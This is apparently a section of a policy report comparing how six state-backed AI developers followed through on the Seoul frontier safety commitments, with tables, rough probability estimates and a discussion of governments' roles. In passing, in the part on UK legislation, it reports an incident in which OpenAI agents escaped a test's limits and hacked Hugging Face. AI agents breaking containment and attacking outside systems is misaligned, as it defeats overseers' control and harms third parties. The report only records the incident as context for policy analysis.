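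Cohere labelled the framework version 1.0 and promised to update it as practices developed. No later version was known by early December 2026. A reseller to American government agencies was still offering the framework in June 2026. In the accompanying sales text, Cohere described it as "specifically designed for public sector deployment", though the document addresses businesses in general.

Cohere has used the framework to win customers, citing it as its approach to secure AI when it announced a partnership in June 2025 to supply defence and allied governments (Cohere, 2025). This is legitimate, since these customers need to know how a supplier protects their data. It gives Cohere a commercial reason to keep the security measures up to date, but no similar reason to add thresholds for severe risks unless customers ask for them.

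Cohere promises to publish evaluation results and model cards, and gives a social bias benchmark as an example of the tests it reports. A model card could comply with the framework without reporting any test for severe risks. The framework sets no threshold for such risks, and no Cohere model is known to have been tested against one.

The case for revising the framework is growing. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* reports that the new money is meant to support Cohere's ambition to build frontier models, so the company will find it harder to argue that such risks are remote from its business. Cohere's objection about immature methods is weakest for hacking, because developers already use public tests such as Cybench. In October 2026 Cohere also bought Aisle, a Czech company that uses AI for cybersecurity, whose staff may be able to run such tests. Under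 the current framework, a test result alone would prevent a release only if the model had become worse than its predecessors.

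## How state backing affected follow-through

State backing made no clear difference to whether a developer published a safety framework. The six state-backed signatories were less likely to have published one than the American signatories, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it almost disappears without the leading American developers. Home governments had several ways to press for better frameworks, but there is little sign that they used any.

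### The six cases side by side

| Developer | State backing | 1. Publishing | 2. Severe risks with thresholds | 3. Applied to released models | 4. Kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Strong: minority shareholding, sponsorship | Yes, February 2025 | Yes, for biological and cyber threats | No published results against its thresholds | No known revision |
| TII | Strong: ownership | No | No | Refusal tests only | Nothing to revise |
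| Mistral AI | Medium: minority shareholding, contracts, sponsorship | No | No | Outside red-teaming of Large 4, findings unpublished | Nothing to revise |
| Cohere | Medium: public money, minority shareholding, sponsorship | Yes, February 2025 | No, with an explanation | No known tests for severe risks | No known revision |
| Naver | Weak: minority shareholding, contracts | Yes, June 2024 | Severe risks, but no capability thresholds | Checks of services, none known for severe risks | Revised July 2026, losing loss of control |
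| Samsung | Weak: minority shareholding | Only a framework for everyday faults | No | No published results | No known revision |

Of the two developers at each level of state backing (strong, medium and weak), one published a framework for severe risks and the other did not. If backing had a strong effect in either direction, this pattern would probably not have appeared, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in six cases. The content of the frameworks doesn't track the strength of backing either. G42, with strong backing, set thresholds, while Cohere, with medium backing, refused to, and Naver, with weak backing, partly did so.

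The six developers are most alike on the third step. None has published a test of a released model against a threshold for severe risk, whatever its relationship with its government.

### Publication rates

On METR's December 2025 list, nine of the eleven American signatories (82%) had published a framework, as had three of the six state-backed signatories (50%). None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. No signatory is known to have changed status since, so this report uses the same figures for December 2026.

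Excluding the Chinese companies, which work under a very different political system, the remaining seventeen developers have twelve frameworks between them. If state backing made no difference, the six state-backed developers would have on average 6 × 12/17 ≈ 4.2 frameworks, but they have about one fewer.

One way to judge how easily chance could produce that shortfall is to suppose the twelve frameworks were handed out at random, at most one to each developer. There are 6,188 ways to do this, and all of them give at least one framework to the six, because there are only eleven American developers.

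| Frameworks among the six | Ways to choose them | Ways to choose the American ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 165 |
| 3 | 20 | 55 | 1,100 |
| 3 or fewer | | | 1,271 |

Luck alone would produce a record this weak or weaker, meaning three or fewer, about 21% of the time (1,271 ÷ 6,188). This is not the probability that state backing had no effect, which cannot be calculated from these numbers.

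The result depends on who and what is counted, so the next table repeats the calculation under other reasonable counting rules. Its last two rows leave out the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

| Rule for counting | State-backed | American | Chance of so few or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | 3 of 6 | 9 of 11 | 21% |
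| Also count the documents from Samsung and IBM | 4 of 6 | 10 of 11 | 27% |
| Original signatories only | 3 of 6 | 7 of 9 | 29% |
| Stop counting Naver after version 2.0 | 2 of 6 | 9 of 11 | 7% |
| Only frameworks with capability thresholds | 1 of 6 | 8 of 11 | 4% |
| METR's list without Forum members | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 61% |
| Thresholds, without Forum members | 1 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 42% |

The best evidence of a real difference is the 4% figure for thresholds, the part of a framework that could force a developer to stop. State-backed developers were much less likely to write them. However, one low figure among several comparisons is less surprising than it would be alone, and this one rises to 42% when the Forum members are excluded. The main divide therefore seems to be between the leading American developers and everyone else. American signatories outside the Forum (IBM, Inflection, xAI,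 Nvidia and Magic) did only slightly better than the six.

SaferAI's grades show the same pattern, but with even fewer cases. The median is 10% for the three state-backed frameworks and 18% for the nine American ones. The state-backed frameworks ranked third, eleventh and twelfth out of twelve. A random ranking would place them this low about 14% of the time (31 of the 220 possible sets of three places add up to 26 or more, as theirs do). The state-backed median is simply Naver's score, so it doesn't reflect the gap between G42's 24% and Cohere's 8%. On a few criteria, the state-backed developers beat most of the others. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave both G42 and Cohere 25% for having a dedicated executive for risk, while the typical developer got 0%.

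### Size, capability and regulated markets

Three other differences could explain the gap between the groups. Large companies can spare staff to write a framework, developers with the strongest models have more reason to write one, and developers that sell in regulated markets may expect to need one anyway. The Forum members have all three characteristics, so it is impossible to say which matters most.

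Size, capability and the strictness of the law do not explain well how the six state-backed developers differ in follow-through. Samsung is by far the largest of the six and published nothing on severe risks, while Magic, an American start-up working on coding models, published a framework with thresholds. Mistral AI has the most capable model of the six and operates under the strictest law, yet it has no public framework. Capability is still the most plausible explanation for the difference between state-backed developers and the others, because a developer at the frontier has models to test and attracts critics who ask about them.

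Wang, Huang and colleagues found a similar divide in an earlier set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the US government had obtained from 2023 onwards. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming, and looked for evidence published by each company by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, and companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

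Cohere is the only one of the six state-backed signatories in that study. It was among eleven companies that scored 0% on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. The score may reflect Cohere's disclosure more than its security, since its framework, published two months after the study's cut-off date, describes limits on access to unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep a promise without publishing evidence of it.

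Mostly American companies averaged 54% on the White House commitments, which suggests that partial compliance is normal for voluntary pledges and that state ownership isn't needed to explain it. The Seoul rate was similar, with twelve frameworks from twenty signatories, although the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the White House commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring mechanism. The Seoul text improved on them by asking for a specific document by a specific date, but it had no monitoring mechanism either.

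The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracked the Seoul promises, was stricter than METR. In a February 2025 announcement carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, it concluded that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and none higher than a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, so the failures extended beyond the state-backed group.

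The American companies are also an imperfect comparison group because they too have government ties. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and joined xAI and Mistral AI in seeking defence partnerships. Public contracts count as a tie under the definition of state backing used for the six. The comparison is therefore between developers with different kinds of state ties, and the American ones are also based in a country whose companies lead the field.

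### Five ways a state could matter

A government can strengthen follow-through in some ways and weaken it in others. An overall comparison could therefore show no effect even if individual governments had a large one.

| Role of the state | What it predicts | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the pledge | Developers sign to please the host and then lose interest | Samsung | Naver |
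| Funder | Public money brings conditions, and conditions bring better frameworks | Cohere, weakly | TII |
| Regulator | Developers follow the law and neglect the pledge | Naver, Mistral AI | G42 |
| Protector | Favoured developers can ignore the pledge at no cost | Mistral AI, TII | G42 |
| Foreign power controlling supplies | Developers that need its technology publish frameworks | G42 | TII |

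### The host and the signatures

A host government wants many signatories on the day of its summit and cares much less whether they all deliver nine months later, at a summit hosted by another government. Samsung fits this explanation best, since it joined a pledge on frontier models although it mainly makes devices, and later attributed its framework to a different commitment.

Naver, South Korea's other signatory, is harder to explain this way because it published its framework in less than four weeks, long before anyone could have called it late. National pride might explain that too, since an early framework from the host country's leading AI company would have reflected well on the summit. But a theory that explains both a prompt framework and a missing one is difficult to test.

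LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge but not the stricter frontier safety commitments. All four attended the same forum, where Prime Minister Han Duck-soo called safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to The Korea Times. Either hosting did not give the government enough influence to sign up every national developer, or the government did not try. These companies therefore provide only a little evidence about the effect of state backing.

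These four also serve as a comparison group for the pledge itself, as do Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, four developers in India's effort to build sovereign models, because none of the eight signed the Seoul commitments. All twelve frameworks that METR knew of in December 2025 came from signatories, so none of the eight had published one that METR recognised. Three of the six state-backed signatories had.

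Signing may therefore have mattered more than state backing. If the three frameworks had been distributed at random among these fourteen developers, signatories would have had all three about 5% of the time (20 of 364 combinations). The comparison is limited because developers that already intended to write a framework were more likely to sign, and because METR might overlook a document that exists only in Korean or Hindi. The eight also have very different ties to their governments, and some may be no more state-backed than Samsung.

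### What governments did about missed frameworks

The governments in Seoul aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies, academics and civil society by the same deadline, the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such proposals would have given officials an obvious occasion to ask which companies had published thresholds.

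RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the Paris summit's programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who co-wrote the commentary, wanted the summit to concentrate on safety, but the omission is a factual matter that the organisers could easily have disputed.

The clearest government statement came from the United Kingdom five months later, in July 2025, when a member of parliament asked what ministers were doing to make sure that all the signatories honoured their commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark added that the UK's AI Security Institute was discussing the implementation of frameworks with all major developers, but did not name a developer that had missed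 the deadline or mention any consequence in the answer.

Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that Clark had used the same sentence five days earlier in reply to a question about Google alone. The institute's discussions were private, so a standard reply is not evidence of inaction, but it put no public pressure on the developers that had published nothing. The UK is also not the home country of any of the six.

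Neither South Korea nor France is known to have commented publicly on a missed framework, although South Korea co-hosted the summit where developers promised the frameworks and France hosted the one where they were due. Each country had a developer that had not delivered its framework, Samsung in South Korea and Mistral AI in France, so criticising TII would have meant criticising a domestic company as well.

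Britain has also been slow to replace the pledge with law. In January 2025, three weeks before the deadline, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, published as the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was a response to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. She asked for an answer by 18 September, but no reply is known.

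In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export-control powers, and the Seoul commitments played no known part. None of the six developers' home governments is known to have intervened in a model's release in this way.

### The 2026 summit in India

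The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, instead of a renewal of the Seoul commitments or a request that the missing signatories explain themselves. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at the opening ceremony as a way to advance inclusive and responsible AI, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

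The companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve the testing of AI in underrepresented languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that national security risks and loss of control came up in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped that the commitments would start a process leading to binding agreements.

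Neither New Delhi promise requires developers to set a threshold or be ready to stop, so the New Delhi text is no substitute for the Seoul commitments. It also did not cancel them, and they have no expiry date. But the summits that were supposed to check on them have moved to other subjects. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety towards adoption and development. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes the same change, from existential risk at the first summit to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

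Of the six state-backed signatories, only Cohere appears on the fullest available list of companies that joined. The list, in *The Big Picture* (2026) by the business consultancy The Asia Group, also names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and the four Indian developers. It introduces the names with "including", so it may be incomplete. The second promise suited Cohere's business, since its research arm used the summit to launch open models for more than 70 languages.

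Two of the others, Mistral AI and G42, were prominent at the event but were not named as signatories. Nolan reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in a keynote that every organisation running AI needs access to its "turn-on and turn-off button". He was referring to the risk that a foreign provider might cut off a customer. G42 came with a contract to help build a supercomputer in India.

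The New Delhi commitments improve on the Seoul ones, which had a deadline but no regular reporting. According to The Asia Group, companies should publish their first findings by the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027, and report progress through the existing Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. If the reporting works, governments will have a better procedure for tracking usage statistics than the risk of biological weapons.

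### Public money without conditions

A funder has more influence than a host because it can withhold the next payment. If funding improved follow-through, the developers with the most public money would have the best frameworks, and frameworks would improve soon after developers received funding.

TII is the strongest counterexample to the prediction that state backing improves follow-through, because it depends entirely on public funds and has published no safety framework. Naver wrote its better framework before the government chose it for the sovereign model programme, and its weaker one afterwards. Cohere's timing gives the prediction only weak support. Its framework appeared two months after Canada's first large grant for computing power, but that was also the week of the Seoul deadline, and the grant had no known safety condition.

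Mistral AI's case shows that a public customer may ask little of a developer on safety. Davies (2025) reported that two Mistral models gave information about the nerve agent VX in tests by Enkrypt AI. Eight months later, the French defence ministry announced its agreement with the company. The agreement has no known condition on severe risks.

Hardly any governments have attached conditions to their backing, so these cases do not show that conditions fail. The only known example is Canada's requirement that Cohere keep working with the country's AI safety institute, which came 20 months after the framework. It will be a useful test if a later payment depends on Cohere meeting the requirement.

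### Law in place of the pledge

The evidence suggests that South Korean and European law influenced follow-through more than state funding did. Version 2.0 of Naver's safety framework follows the categories of South Korea's AI Basic Act. Mistral AI is supervised by the EU's AI Office but has not publicly fulfilled the commitment it made in Seoul. Both developers seem to have focused on what regulators would check.

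A law can also make frameworks more complete without making companies more willing to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, although several of them weakened their promises to pause.

A law's requirements probably matter more than whether a law exists. California requires a large frontier developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website, as METR quotes the statute. A developer can satisfy the European Code of Practice by sending the full text to the regulator, so it could keep its framework private. South Korea's duties on severe risks begin at a level of computing power that no Korean model is known to have reached, so a developer might comply there without writing a framework.

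G42 is the main exception, because it published even though no domestic law required it to. Canada had no such law either, but Cohere is only a partial exception because it also sells abroad. Law therefore explains much about how frameworks changed after 2025 but little about who published by the deadline.

### Protection from a cost that nobody paid

A national champion might ignore a pledge because its government will shield it from the consequences. Mistral AI and TII look like obvious examples.

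However, state backing could have protected developers only if those without it faced consequences, and they faced almost none. IBM and Inflection AI also published no framework for severe risks, and neither is known to have lost a contract or been sanctioned over it. The British minister's answer covered every signatory in the same words.

The only visible penalty for Mistral AI was to its reputation, and it did the company little harm. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. Two months later Mistral raised €3 billion from private investors led by Samsung. The institute gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and described poor safety as a global problem, not a regional one. The failing grades outside Europe suggest that European state sponsorship is not the main cause of Mistral's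 grade.

State protection could matter more when rules are binding. France's opposition to parts of the AI Act in 2023 would have spared Mistral AI some legal duties if it had succeeded. As the EU starts to enforce those duties, a government could try to shield its national champion from enforcement. A public intervention by France in a case against Mistral would be much stronger evidence for this explanation than anything that happened under the Seoul pledge.

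### The foreign supplier

The United States controls technology that all six developers use, which gives it a kind of influence their home governments lack. G42 fits this explanation best, but if needing American technology were enough to make a developer publish a framework, TII should have published one too. G42's closer ties to American companies could explain the difference, but the known American conditions do not require thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

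The US government has since shown little interest in adding such conditions. Nolan reports that in New Delhi, the White House's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build their own capabilities on American technology. A government competing to sell chips and models abroad has a reason to keep its terms simple. It might still insist on security, because stolen technology would help China, but requiring safety frameworks could lead customers to buy elsewhere.

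G42 is now becoming a supplier of computing power itself. According to The Asia Group, it plans to build a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras, Abu Dhabi's AI university and an Indian public research centre, for use by universities, start-ups and the government. G42 could require developers who train large models on it to have a safety framework, much as the US government could have required one from G42, but no such condition on the supercomputer's use is known.
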